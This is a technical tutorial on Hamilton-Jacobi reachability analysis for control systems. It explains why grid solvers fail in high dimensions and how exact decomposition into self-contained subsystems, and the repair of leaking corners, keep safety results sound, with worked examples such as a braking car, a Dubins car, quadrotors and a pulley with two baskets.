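# Splitting a high-dimensional safety analysis into tractable pieces without losing soundness

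## What a reachability analysis computes and why dimension defeats it

Reachability analysis is a control engineering technique for working out where a moving system can end up. Run backward from a failure, it finds the states in which the failure has become unavoidable. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, a 2017 tutorial by Bansal, Chen and colleagues, lists automatic aircraft landing, aerial refuelling and quadrotor control among the technique's uses. A proof of safety has to cover every possible course of events, and a simulation follows only one at a time, so simulation can't replace reachability analysis. The most general version, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, handles nonlinear motion, hostile disturbances and danger zones of any shape. But the amount of computation multiplies with every variable used to describe the system, and the direct calculation becomes impractical at around four to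 six variables.

### A car that has to stop

A car is heading for a stalled truck. The gap z in metres and the car's speed v in metres per second make up the *state*, x = (z, v). The driver's braking u is the *control*, a deceleration between 0 and 6 m/s². Slopes and bad road surface are the *disturbance* d, which can add or subtract up to 1 m/s². The gap shrinks at rate v, and the speed changes at rate −u + d until the car stops. The *unsafe set* is every state with z ≤ 0.

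Road conditions are uncertain, so the analysis assumes the worst case, in which the car can brake at only 5 m/s². From speed v, the car then needs v²/10 metres to stop, which is 40 metres at 20 m/s. If the gap is v²/10 or less, the analysis cannot guarantee that the car will stop in time, even if it has not yet hit anything.

That lost region is the *backward reachable tube*, the set of states from which the worst disturbance brings the system into the unsafe set at some moment within the time horizon, whatever the control does. The *backward reachable set* is defined the same way, but for a single given later moment. With the truck the two coincide, because the modelled car never backs out of a collision. They differ if we replace the truck with a train on a level crossing five metres wide. A car doing 20 m/s ten metres short of the crossing will travel between 26 and 42 metres in the next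 two seconds, depending on the braking and the road. In the model it is then past the crossing, so its initial state is not in the two-second backward reachable set, even though the car has driven through the train. Safety analysis therefore needs the tube. Older papers may call the tube the "reachable set", as Mitchell and Tomlin (2002) do in *Overapproximating Reachable Sets by Hamilton-Jacobi Projections*.

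The result also depends on the time horizon. In two seconds of full braking from 20 m/s, the car covers 30 metres, so the two-second tube for the truck extends only to a gap of 30 metres. A car 35 metres away is outside the tube but still hits the truck a little over half a second after the horizon ends. To include all such collisions, the horizon must be long enough for the tube to stop growing, which takes four seconds at this speed.

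A disturbance can also be another agent. Mitchell and Tomlin's main example has two identical aircraft flying in two dimensions, one trying to cause a collision and the other trying to avoid it. The evader's turning is the control, and the pursuer's is the disturbance. Three variables describe the state, two for relative position and one for relative heading. The tube is widest when the aircraft fly in opposite directions. When they fly in the same direction, it is no bigger than the collision circle, because a pursuer with no speed advantage cannot close the gap.

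### The game and its equation

Whether a crash is avoidable is a yes-or-no question, and the method turns it into a number. Choose a function g(x) that is zero or negative exactly on the unsafe set; for the car, g(x) = z will do. Score each trajectory by the smallest value g takes along the way, which is the closest approach to danger. The control tries to make this score large and the disturbance tries to make it small. The *value function* V is the score when both play as well as they can, with time τ remaining:

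V(τ, x) = inf_δ sup_u min_{0 ≤ s ≤ τ} g(x(s))

Here x(s) is the state after s seconds, starting from x, u is a whole plan of control over time, and δ is a rule that turns each such plan into a disturbance. "Sup" picks the best plan for the control, and "inf" picks the worst rule. To make the game fair, Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, let the rule respond only to what the control has done up to the present instant. The disturbance still moves second, and Mitchell and Tomlin note that this can give it a slight advantage, which makes the analysis err on the cautious side.

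The tube is exactly the set of states where V ≤ 0. For the car and the truck, V equals z − vτ + 2.5τ² while τ is less than the stopping time v/5, and z − v²/10 from then on.

Most systems have no such formula, and V has to come out of an equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, write it this way:

max{ ∂V/∂τ − H(x, ∇V), V − g(x) } = 0, with V(0, x) = g(x)

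H(x, λ) = max_u min_d λ · f(x, u, d)

The function f gives the rate of change of the state, which for the car is the pair (−v, −u + d). ∇V is the list of slopes of V, one per state variable, and λ is a placeholder for that list. The product λ · f is the rate at which the value changes as the state moves. The Hamiltonian, H, is that rate under the best control and the worst disturbance.

A maximum of zero means that neither expression in the braces is ever positive and that at least one of them is zero at every point. V − g cannot be positive because the closest approach over the whole horizon includes the present moment. Where the closest approach is still to come, the other expression is zero, so ∂V/∂τ = H. In the car example, ∂V/∂τ is −v + 5τ. The slopes of V are 1 and −τ, so H = −v + 6τ − τ, which is also −v + 5τ. If the car is already backing away from the truck, the gap is smallest now,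 so V equals g and V − g is zero.

The slopes also give a controller. V falls as speed rises, so full braking maximises λ · f. All this describes an *avoid problem*. In a *reach problem*, the control is chosen to steer the system into a set, such as a landing pad, and the maximum and minimum in H are swapped.

### Stepping backward on a grid

A grid solver stores one value at each point of a lattice over the state space, starting from V = g with no time remaining. It then lengthens the remaining time in small steps. *LevelSetPy* (Molu, 2025), a software package for graphics processors, gives the standard method. The solver estimates slopes from the differences between neighbouring points, using the neighbour on the side that information flows from. The Lax-Friedrichs formula turns the slopes into a value of H and adds artificial smoothing to keep the calculation stable. A time-stepping rule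 then adds H times the step length to the old value.

Computing a tube requires one more operation. In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) keep the smaller of the old and new values at every point, so a state that has become unsafe stays unsafe. They also keep the time steps short enough that the fastest motion crosses at most three quarters of a grid cell in one step.

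For example, at a gap of 30 metres and 20 m/s, the starting value is 30, the slopes are 1 and 0, and H is −20. The simplest rule with a step of 0.04 seconds gives 29.2, and the exact value is 29.204. After fifty steps, the stored value is −0.2 and the exact value is 0. The error is small and happens to fall on the cautious side.

### What each further variable costs

The solver needs a value at every grid point, because the update at each point uses the values at neighbouring points. With 101 points per variable, a grid over n variables has 101ⁿ points, and each value takes 8 bytes at the usual double precision.

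| Variables | Example | Grid points | Memory for one copy of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | braking car | 10,201 | 82 kilobytes |
| 3 | two aircraft, relative coordinates | 1.03 million | 8.2 megabytes |
| 4 | two-vehicle pursuit | 104 million | 832 megabytes |
| 6 | two aircraft, absolute coordinates | 1.06 trillion | 8.5 terabytes |
| 10 | quadrotor near hover | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 884 million terabytes |

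The computation also needs working memory. Halving the grid spacing in six variables multiplies the number of points by 64 and the work by 128, because the time step must be halved too. At about 100 points per variable, a computer with a thousand times the memory could handle only one and a half more variables.

The table lists the two-aircraft problem twice, in different coordinates, and the entries differ by a factor of a million. Givens and colleagues use this reduction to get a trustworthy answer for their six-variable test case from the three-variable game. It works because a collision between the two aircraft depends only on their relative position and heading. Some other systems split into self-contained subsystems, which is a different and more widely useful property.

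In *OptimizedDP*, Bui, Giovanis and colleagues (2022) analysed a six-variable model of an underwater vehicle in about 24 hours on a 16-thread processor. They could use 25 points per variable, or about 244 million in all. Over a hundred metres of the car's road, the points would be about four metres apart. They regard six variables as the practical limit for a personal computer with 32 gigabytes of memory.

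Graphics processors have since made the computation much faster. Weekly and Bayen's solver, published in November 2026, computes the two-aircraft tube in 8.9 milliseconds with 51 points per variable and in 102 milliseconds with 101, fast enough to redo the analysis while a robot is moving. A four-variable pursuit takes 16 milliseconds with 31 points per variable and 222 with 51. The computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables; as they put it, "we only move the constants." They stop at four variables and recommend decomposition or learned approximations beyond that. Molu, Renganathan and Cho (2026) point out in *HJ-Gauss* that faster chips shorten the run but don't reduce the memory the grid needs. They replace the grid with random samples, whose memory use grows only in proportion to the number of variables. On two-player pursuit games, their answers differ from the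 grid's by a relative error of 3 to 20 percent.

Without a grid solution, researchers also have no reference for measuring an approximation's error. Givens and colleagues could count their method's mistakes on the aircraft problems, but had no true answer to compare with for a nine-variable system of three vehicles or a thirteen-variable quadrotor. Similarly, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, could check their small test system against a grid solution but had no reference boundary for the quadrotor. The error therefore can't be measured for the systems that most need an approximation, so it is important to know in advance whether the method errs on the side of safety.

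### Errors that fall on the safe side

A computed unsafe region is *sound*, or *conservative*, if it contains the entire true tube, so that no unsafe state is classified as safe. A set that contains the true one is an *over-approximation*. One way to get an over-approximation of the tube is to compute a function that is nowhere larger than V, because that function is zero or negative wherever V is.

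The car example shows why the direction of an error matters more than its size. If an analyst assumes worst-case braking of only 4 m/s², the computed stopping distance at 20 m/s is 50 metres instead of 40, and the car brakes ten metres earlier than necessary. If the analyst forgets the disturbance and assumes 6 m/s², the computed distance is 33 metres. This error is smaller, under seven metres, but it means that a car 36 metres from the truck counts as safe. Even if the driver brakes fully from there, the car can hit the truck at 6.3 m/s, about 23 km/h.

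The usual way to use a tube makes this worse. Mitchell and Tomlin describe a controller that allows any action while the state is outside the tube and applies the optimal one at the boundary. If the computed boundary lies inside the true tube, the controller intervenes too late to keep the system safe, whereas a computed tube that is too large only makes it intervene earlier than necessary. For a reach problem, the safe direction of error is reversed, so the computed set should contain only states from which the target can be reached.

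Soundness alone is easy to achieve, though, because an analysis that declares every state unsafe never misses an unsafe one. Givens and colleagues produced such an analysis with a neural network trained to replace the grid. In one experiment, they removed the part of the training that discourages labeling everything unsafe. On the two-aircraft problem, the network then missed no unsafe state but labeled every safe state unsafe. Used as a controller, it constantly overrode the pilot, and 34.8 percent of flights from safe starting points, where some maneuver would have avoided a collision, ended in one, compared with 17.8 percent with no safety controller. This is probably because the override steers by the slopes of the learned function, and a function can be negative everywhere without having sensible slopes. A useful analysis therefore has to be tight as well as sound, and the two need to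 be measured separately.

Even an exact tube protects only against what its author put into the model. If rain cuts the car's worst-case braking from 5 to 4 m/s², the true stopping distance is 50 metres, and the 40-metre answer is 10 metres too short. A tube computed for the gap to the truck ahead also gives no protection against a truck behind. Givens and colleagues tested the first kind of failure by making the pursuing aircraft faster, and the evader slower, than their controller assumed. Versions trained with a safety margin kept their collision rate until the speed error was roughly as large as the margin (about 5 percent for a margin of 0.05), then collided more often. The version without a margin tolerated almost no error. Weekly and Bayen argue for recomputing the tube on board because of the same weakness, since a tube computed last month doesn't account for today's wind.

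The grid solution also has its own error, which people tend to forget because they use the grid as the reference for everything else. The artificial smoothing raises V where its surface curves like a valley and lowers it where it curves like a ridge, so it can move the boundary either way. On the four-variable pursuit problem, Weekly and Bayen's tube was 7.1 to 7.5 percent smaller than the standard Stanford library's. Neither program had a bug, but they handled the edge of the grid differently and used different amounts of smoothing. With both choices matched, the tubes agreed to within 0.6 percent. If the larger tube was closer to the truth, the smaller one classified about one unsafe state in fourteen as safe.

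Mitchell and Tomlin checked their solver against an exact solution for the two identical aircraft and found that the error shrank as the grid got finer. Lee and colleagues prove that the exact version of their scheme, without the neural network, converges to the true value as its steps in time and space go to zero. But convergence in the limit does not determine the sign of the error at a grid spacing that is practical to compute. If an engineer has a bound on that error, say half a metre for the car, they can restore soundness by treating every state with a computed value of 0.5 or less as unsafe. Without a bound, the grid's tube is a very good estimate, but states along its edge may be misclassified.

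## Finding subsystems that can be solved separately

A grid over six variables is too large for most computers, but two grids over four variables each are manageable. The analysis therefore becomes practical if an engineer can split a six-variable system into two four-variable ones and combine the two answers without error. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2016) identifies when this is possible. The subsystems may share state variables and even respond to the same control.

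The idea started with systems whose parts share no variables. In *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, Chen and Tomlin (2015) used a simple quadrotor model in which acceleration along x has no effect on motion along y. One quadrotor chases another, and they collide if they come within one unit of each other in both directions. Their relative motion has four variables, a position and a velocity in each direction. Chen and Tomlin solved a two-variable problem for each direction, then took the larger of the two values at each moment. With k grid points per variable, the work grew as k² instead of k⁴. They checked the result against about 24 million points on a boundary known from a formula. The largest error was within one grid spacing, and the average was about a tenth of that.

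Most vehicles can't be split into fully independent subsystems. A car's heading affects both its x position and its y position, so any useful split has to include the heading in both subsystems.

### Testing for self-contained subsystems

Chen and colleagues divide the state into three groups, z = (z₁, z₂, z_c). The variables in z_c are the shared ones. The split works if the rates of change have this form:

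dz₁/dt = f₁(z₁, z_c, u)

dz₂/dt = f₂(z₂, z_c, u)

dz_c/dt = f_c(z_c, u)

The first subsystem is (z₁, z_c) and the second is (z₂, z_c). Each is a *self-contained subsystem*, meaning that its evolution depends only on its own variables and the inputs. For example, removing z₂ from the model does not change how z₁ and z_c evolve. The method extends to any number of subsystems.

A diagram makes self-contained groups of variables easy to identify. Li and Chen (2019), in *Guaranteed-Safe Approximate Reachability via State Dependency-Based Decomposition*, draw an arrow from each variable to every variable that appears in its rate of change. A group is self-contained if no arrow leaves it. The smallest self-contained group containing a given variable consists of that variable and every variable that can be reached from it by following arrows.

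The Dubins car, a standard model of a vehicle that steers at constant speed v, has three variables:

dp_x/dt = v cos θ, dp_y/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = ω

The derivatives of p_x and p_y each depend on only one state variable, the heading θ. The derivative of θ is the control, the turn rate ω, and depends on no state variable. So z₁ is p_x, z₂ is p_y and z_c is θ, and the subsystems are (p_x, θ) and (p_y, θ).

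The unsafe set has to split as well. Chen and colleagues use a square obstacle, |p_x| ≤ 0.5 and |p_y| ≤ 0.5, which is the intersection of two infinite strips. One strip restricts only p_x and the other only p_y, and each serves as the unsafe set for one subsystem.

### Solving and recombining the Dubins car

Suppose the car moves at 1 metre per second and can turn at up to 1 radian per second. We want the backward reachable set for exactly half a second ahead. Consider the cars pointing along the x axis (θ = 0).

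In the x subsystem, such a car advances 0.5 metres if it drives straight and 0.479 metres if it turns as hard as it can. If p_x is between −0.979 and 0, the car ends up in the x strip whatever it does. In the y subsystem, a hard turn moves the car 0.122 metres sideways, so it can't leave the y strip if p_y is between −0.378 and 0.378. A grid solver does the same calculation for every heading.

The two answers are sets in different planes, one with axes p_x and θ and the other with axes p_y and θ. *Back-projection* puts them in the same space by extending each set to all values of the coordinate it lacks. The final answer is the overlap of the extended sets. For cars pointing along the x axis, the overlap is a rectangle 0.979 metres long and 0.755 metres wide.

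Values can be recombined in the same way. For a set at a single moment, the score is g at that moment, so V is the best g the control can achieve. If g₁ = |p_x| − 0.5 and g₂ = |p_y| − 0.5, the larger of the two is zero or negative exactly on the square, and the recombined value is V = max(V₁, V₂).

A car at p_x = −0.8 and p_y = 0.2 has V₁ = −0.179 and V₂ = −0.178. The maximum of the two is negative, so the car can't avoid being in the square. If it starts at p_y = 0.45 instead, V₂ rises to 0.072, so the maximum is positive and the car is safe. The y subsystem also supplies the steering command, a hard left turn. Half a second later the car is at p_y = 0.572, about seven centimetres clear of the square.

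Chen and colleagues computed this set for the same square and half second, both on a full three-variable grid and by decomposition. The two results were indistinguishable when overlaid. With 251 points per variable, the full computation took about 80 minutes on an ordinary desktop computer, and the decomposed one took about 30 seconds. Most of that speedup comes from using fewer grid points, 126,000 instead of 15.8 million.

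### Why the recombination is exact

This works even though both subsystems share a steering wheel, because the car only has to be outside one of the strips to stay out of the square. The car therefore doesn't need to follow both subsystems' best plans, which may be incompatible, as when the x subsystem's is to go straight and the y subsystem's is to turn left.

The proof turns this observation into logic. Write "out₁" for "the car ends outside the x strip" and "out₂" for "the car ends outside the y strip". A state is safe if:

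there exists a control plan u such that (out₁ or out₂)

Any plan that makes "out₁ or out₂" true makes at least one of the two true by itself. So the statement is equivalent to:

(there exists a u such that out₁) or (there exists a u such that out₂)

"There exists" has distributed over "or", so each half now concerns a single strip. Because the subsystems are self-contained, whether a plan achieves out₁ depends only on the starting values of p_x and θ. The first half is therefore true exactly when the x subsystem is safe, and the second exactly when the y subsystem is safe. The whole car is safe if either subsystem is safe and unsafe if both are unsafe, so its unsafe set is the intersection of the back-projected sets. Chen, Herbert and Tomlin (2016), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Guaranteed Safety Analysis via System Decomposition*, prove the same theorem in terms of unsafe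 states, where "for every control" distributes over "and".

Reaching a union of targets works for the same reason. A state is good if some plan takes the car to target 1 or target 2, so we can check each target separately. The set for the full system is the union of the back-projected sets, and the recombined value is min(V₁, V₂), because the control in a reach problem minimizes the value. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the target p_x ≤ 0.5 or p_y ≤ 0.5.

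"Exact" here means that recombining adds no error. Any error in the two smaller grids remains, but taking a maximum or minimum can't amplify it. If each subsystem's value is within 0.02 of the truth, so is the recombined value, and the engineer can restore soundness with the same margin of 0.02. The smaller grids should also be slightly more accurate, since the solver's artificial smoothing grows with the number of variables.

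### Shared controls and shared disturbances

The argument fails if we replace "or" with "and". Suppose the car must reach the square instead of avoiding it. It now has to end in both strips under one plan. Knowing that each strip can be reached isn't enough, because reaching them may require different plans. *What is Reachability Decomposition?*, an online explainer from Herbert's research group, gives an example where the car must turn right to enter one strip and left to enter the other, so it misses the square whichever way it turns.

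Avoiding a union has the same problem. If the car has to stay out of both strips, showing that it can avoid each one separately doesn't guarantee that it can avoid both. The recombined unsafe set is then too small, so the analysis treats some unsafe states as safe. These states are among the "leaking corners" that *Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations* (2025) tries to eliminate.

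The conflict disappears if u₁ acts only on z₁, u₂ acts only on z₂, and no control affects the shared variables z_c. The system can then carry out both plans at once, so "there exists" distributes over "and" too. The Dubins car does not meet the last condition because its one control changes the shared heading.

Disturbances complicate even the good cases. With a disturbance, a state is safe if, for every rule the disturbance might follow, there exists a plan such that out₁ or out₂ holds. For example, one gust that rotates the car might trap it in the x strip and a different gust might trap it in the y strip, with no single gust doing both. The car is then safe, but each subsystem on its own is unsafe, so the recombined unsafe set includes the state, which is an error on the cautious side.

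Chen and colleagues' results for backward reachable sets are as follows. "Conservative" means that their proof guarantees only the safe direction of error.

| Problem | Shared controls | Separate controls | Shared controls and shared disturbance | Separate controls and shared disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid an intersection | exact | exact | conservative | conservative |
| Reach a union | exact | exact | conservative | conservative |
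| Avoid a union | not recoverable | exact | not recoverable | conservative |
| Reach an intersection | not recoverable | exact | not recoverable | conservative |

The results in the first two columns also hold if each subsystem has its own disturbance. Chen and colleagues tested this on the Dubins car by adding disturbances to both position coordinates and to the heading. The heading disturbance acts on both subsystems, and with it the recombined region was slightly larger than the true one. When they set the heading disturbance to zero, the two regions matched.

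The table covers sets at a single moment. Tubes need further conditions, because the car could enter the x strip at one time and the y strip at another without ever being in the square.

An adversary causes similar problems when researchers split the task instead of the state. In *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert (2026) consider a system that must reach a goal and then complete a second task. Without a disturbance, one can solve the second task first and use its value function to define a new target for the first. With a disturbance, they prove this exact only if starting the second task later never makes the overall task easier. Visiting several targets before a deadline meets this condition, since a later start leaves less time. But the condition can fail if the constraints become stricter after the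 first target, and they give a counterexample where the decomposition produces the wrong value.

### From six variables to ten, and to forty

Chen and colleagues' main avoid example is a quadrotor that does backflips in a vertical plane. It has six variables: horizontal position and velocity, vertical position and velocity, and the angle and rate of rotation. Both velocities depend on the angle, so the rotation variables are shared. That leaves two subsystems of four variables:

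(p_x, v_x, φ, ω) and (p_y, v_y, φ, ω)

Both propellers affect both subsystems, so the subsystems share controls. But the obstacle is a square, which is an intersection of sets from the two subsystems, and the decomposition is exact for avoiding an intersection even when controls are shared. Earlier researchers had replaced this model with a series of simpler ones because they couldn't solve it in full.

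At 101 points per variable, two four-variable grids have about 208 million points and need 1.7 gigabytes for one copy of each value function. The single six-variable grid needs about 5,100 times as much memory. To avoid rebuilding that grid when recombining, Chen and Tomlin recommend computing the recombined value only near the states of interest. For a flying quadrotor, this means looking up V₁ and V₂ at the current state and taking the larger.

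The quadrotor near hover has ten variables and splits more cleanly, into subsystems of four, four and two variables for motion along x, y and z. Each direction has its own control and its own wind disturbance. Chen and colleagues used it for a reach problem, where the quadrotor has to get into a box within one second. The box is an intersection of the subsystems' targets, and splitting the problem is exact here because the subsystems share nothing. The three grids need about as much memory as the two for the backflipping quadrotor, since the extra two-variable grid is tiny.

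No one could compare these two results with a full grid solution, because none exists. The direct evidence comes from the three-variable car, and confidence in the larger results depends on the proof. An engineer who relies on them should therefore check that the equations have the required form. A small coupling that the model leaves out would invalidate the split. For example, drag that depends on total speed would link the two velocities.

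If two subsystems each have m variables of their own, the split divides the number of grid points by kᵐ/2, where k is the number of points per variable. This factor doesn't depend on how many variables the subsystems share, but shared variables still add to the size of each subsystem. Li and Chen describe a five-variable car whose states are its two position coordinates, heading, speed and turn rate. Both coordinates depend on heading and speed, and heading depends on turn rate, so the exact split gives two subsystems of four variables each. At 101 points per variable, the split needs about 50 times fewer points than the full grid, but each subsystem is already near the practical limit.

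The analysis can handle many more variables when subsystems have separate controls and share only one variable. Researchers test neural network solvers on a 40-variable system with one "publisher" and 39 "subscribers". The publisher affects every subscriber, but no subscriber affects the publisher or another subscriber. Each subscriber has its own control. Lee and colleagues show how to compute the true answer at any state. The publisher follows a known exponential decay that no control can change, so each subscriber becomes a one-variable problem, and its control can move it anywhere within a known interval. The target requires the publisher's square plus the average of the subscribers' squares to be small, so the best plan brings every subscriber as close to zero as possible. The computation then only requires a search over the arrival time.

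This gives researchers a correct answer to check against, which they usually lack in high dimensions. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) used a decomposition to score two neural methods on a version of this system. DeepReach, which trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, recovered 38 percent of the true tube's volume. A version that also learned from simulated trajectories recovered 97 percent. The benchmark is unusually favorable, since a system with that much structure hardly needs a neural network. Good results on it are weaker evidence about systems whose variables are all coupled.

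### Systems that do not split

Many systems fail the test. The simplest example is a chain, in which each variable sets the rate of the one before it. In Li and Chen's four-variable chain, z₂ drives z₁, z₃ drives z₂, z₄ drives z₃ and the control drives z₄. Since z₁ depends directly or indirectly on all the other variables, the smallest self-contained group containing it is the whole system. If the unsafe set depends on z₁, as it would if z₁ were a position, the analysis must still include all four variables. The exact method also can't split their six-variable bicycle model of a car, which they call tightly coupled.

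Whether a system splits can also depend on the choice of coordinates. The game between two aircraft has three variables if we measure relative position in a frame that turns with the evader. In that frame, the evader's turning makes each position coordinate's rate of change depend on the other coordinate, so the system doesn't split. It does split in a frame that doesn't turn, but we then need both headings as well as the two relative positions. Each of the two subsystems then has three variables, which is no improvement on the original problem.

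Sometimes the unsafe set can't be split even though the motion can. For example, a round obstacle isn't the intersection of a condition on p_x and a condition on p_y. In such cases, Chen, Herbert and Tomlin project the unsafe set onto each subsystem, keeping only that subsystem's coordinates. For a disc, this gives the enclosing square, which has 27 percent more area. The answer is no longer exact, but it is still sound because any plan that avoids the square also avoids the disc.

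For linear systems, Bansal and colleagues describe a decomposition based on Schur's method, a standard change of coordinates in linear algebra. It solves the subsystems separately and intersects their back-projections, which gives a slightly conservative over-approximation of the reachable set. According to *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021), decomposition gives exact guarantees for nonlinear systems only if they are fully decoupled or have self-contained subsystems. For other nonlinear systems, an engineer can remove a dependency between subsystems by treating the missing variable as a disturbance, which keeps the analysis sound but makes it more conservative.

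## Checking that recombined results do not miss unsafe states

Two baskets hang from the ends of a rope that runs over a pulley, and the pulley is sinking at half a metre per second. A motor can turn the pulley, which raises one basket and lowers the other at up to one metre per second. Let z₁ and z₂ be the baskets' heights above a safety line, in metres, and let u be the speed at which the motor raises basket 1:

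dz₁/dt = u − 0.5

dz₂/dt = −u − 0.5

Here u lies between −1 and 1. Both baskets start half a metre above the line, and the system fails if either one reaches it.

Each basket is a self-contained subsystem with one variable. Considered alone, either basket can stay above the line forever, because the motor can raise it at 0.5 metres per second and cancel the sinking. Solving the two subsystems separately and combining the answers therefore leads to the false conclusion that the whole system is safe forever. The motor can only raise one basket by lowering the other. The sum of the heights starts at one metre and falls by one metre per second whatever the motor does, so at least one basket reaches the line within a second.

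The unsafe set here is a union, so the recombined value is the smaller of the two subsystem values, which is min(z₁, z₂) for every time horizon. With τ seconds remaining, the true value is

V = min{ z₁, z₂, (z₁ + z₂ − τ)/2 }

At the starting state with one second remaining, the recombined value is 0.5 and the true value is 0. A finer grid wouldn't reduce this error, because both subsystem values are already exact. The error also grows with τ. The true tube contains every state with z₁ + z₂ ≤ τ, so it eventually covers any given state, while the recombined tube never grows.

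Now suppose the system fails only if both baskets are at or below the line at the same time. If the motor keeps raising basket 1 at full speed, basket 2 crosses the line after a third of a second, but basket 1 never does, so the system never fails. The subsystem answers are the same as before, but combining them now gives the correct result.

### Leaking corners

A *leaking corner* is a state where the recombined value differs from the true value because the subsystems' best controls are incompatible. *Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations* explains that leaking corners arise in avoiding a union and reaching an intersection, the two problems where shared controls make the true value unrecoverable. The recombined value at these states is always too optimistic, because a single plan for both subsystems can't do better for either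 than a plan made for that subsystem alone.

A leaking corner can still be classified correctly. With a one-second horizon, the baskets' leaking corners are all the states in which the heights differ by less than one metre. If both baskets are five metres up, the recombined value is 5 and the true value is 4.5, so the state is safe either way. The recombined result misclassifies only the states in which both baskets are above the line and their heights add up to one metre or less.

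Two controls that look separate can still cause the problem if they share a limit. The 2025 paper's running example is a point that can move in the plane at up to 1 metre per second in any direction. It has one control for the x axis and one for the y axis, but the speed limit applies to their combination. Each subsystem's best plan uses the full speed along its own axis, and carrying out both would require 1.41 metres per second along the diagonal. The exactness results for separate controls therefore apply only if choosing one control doesn't restrict the others, which might not be true of two motors that draw on one battery.

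### Checking that the subsystems can use the same control

One repair is to record each subsystem's computed value together with its *admissible control set*, the set of all controls that achieve that value. He, Gong and colleagues (2023) introduced this set in *Admissible-Control-Reconstruction*. If the two subsystems' sets overlap, any control in the overlap achieves both values at once.

For basket 1, the value is its present height, and any u from 0.5 to 1 preserves it. For basket 2, the admissible controls run from −1 to −0.5. The intervals don't overlap, so no single u is admissible for both baskets.

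Gong, Jeong and Herbert (2024), in *Synthesizing Control Lyapunov-Value Functions for High-Dimensional Systems Using System Decomposition*, turned this into a step-by-step check that works for systems with several controls. They were solving a related problem, bringing a system to rest at a chosen rate, but the logic is the same. Starting from a given state, the algorithm does the following:

1. Compute the controls that keep each subsystem on course for its value over the next short time step. For systems whose motion depends linearly on the control, this is one linear inequality per subsystem.
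2. Intersect the two sets for the shared control. If the intersection is empty, stop.
3. Otherwise pick a control from the intersection, move the whole system forward one step and repeat.

If the run reaches the end of the horizon, the recombined value at the starting state is exact. An engineer can check a single state this way without building a full-dimensional grid. Gong and colleagues prove that if the sets overlap at all times throughout a region whose boundary has a constant recombined value, the recombined value is exact on the whole region.

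A run that stops early is less informative, because a different choice in the third step might have kept it going and because the recombined value can be right even when the sets never overlap. Suppose basket 1 is 0.1 metres above the line, basket 2 is 2 metres above it and the horizon is one second. The admissible intervals are still disjoint, but the motor can hold basket 1 steady while basket 2 sinks to 1 metre. The lowest height is then 0.1 metres, which matches the recombined value. Basket 2 doesn't achieve its own best value, but it stays high enough not to affect the minimum. An empty overlap is therefore only a warning, and treating every such state as unsafe would be sound but often much too cautious.

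He and colleagues report exact reachable sets when the goal or failure set splits exactly, and conservative approximations when it doesn't. They tested the method on a three-variable system and a six-variable one. Their code for the Dubins car counts wrongly included and wrongly excluded states separately, which is good practice because only one of those errors is dangerous.

### Comparing values and repairing locally

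The 2025 paper compares values instead of controls, using the idea that one subsystem may have room to spare. It considers a single later moment, so we ask where the baskets can be after exactly one second.

Suppose basket 1 is the lower one. With the motor at full speed in its favour, it ends half a metre higher, at z₁ + 0.5. Basket 2 then ends at z₂ − 1.5, which is 2 metres below its own best result of z₂ + 0.5. If basket 2 starts at least 2 metres above basket 1, it still finishes no lower than basket 1, and the recombined value is right. Otherwise, the recombined value is wrong. For example, baskets that start at 0.5 and 3 metres end at 1 and 1.5, and the recombined value of 1 is correct. Baskets that both start at 0.5 metres also have a recombined value of 1, but their true value is 0.

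In general, a state is a leaking corner if |V₁ − V₂| < Δ, where Δ is the amount the subsystem with room to spare loses when the control is chosen for the other. The test needs little extra computation because V₁ and V₂ are already available.

At each time step, the repair algorithm starts by recomputing the values of the states that this test flags, using the ordinary full-dimensional update. Wherever a new value differs from the recombined one, the algorithm also recomputes the neighbouring states, and it continues outward until the new and recombined values agree. The paper compares the results with a direct solution on the same grid, counting two values as equal if they differ by no more than 0.001.

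| Test | Wrong points before repair | Wrong points after repair | Direct computation | Decomposition and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 variables, 1 time step | 200 of 10,201 | 0 | 0.033 s | 0.002 s |
| 2 variables, 10 time steps | 1,344 of 10,201 | 0 | 0.336 s | 0.165 s |
| 6 variables, 1 time step | 3.89 million of 85.8 million | 0 | not reported | 49.6 s |

The two-variable test uses the moving point, which has to end up inside a square. The six-variable system is a quadrotor much like the backflipping one and also has shared controls, but its unsafe set is a union of two regions, which we can picture as a wall and the ground.

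The repair worked in every comparison, but it quickly became slow. In two variables, the method was about 16 times faster than direct computation after one step and only twice as fast after ten. By then the repair took 97 percent of the time, because the region of wrong values widens as the horizon gets longer. The comparison slightly understates the method's speed, since the repair ran as ordinary Python code and the direct solver was highly parallel. For the quadrotor, computing a tenth of a second of flight took 263 seconds. At that rate, a full second would take about 44 minutes, or longer if the region of wrong values keeps growing.

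The repair also loses much of the memory saving from decomposition, because the published algorithm stores a value for every point of the full grid. The quadrotor test used only 21 points per variable, so one copy of these values takes about 690 megabytes. At 101 points per variable, one copy would take 8.5 terabytes, the same as with the direct method.

After ten steps in two variables, the test flagged 1,001 points, so it missed at least 343 of the 1,344 wrong ones. The outward search then found the rest. With grid points 0.08 apart and a threshold of 0.2, the test flagged only points within two cells of the square's diagonals. The next band out, three cells from the diagonals, contains 380 points. The solver's smoothing probably spread the errors about one cell further than the exact theory predicts.

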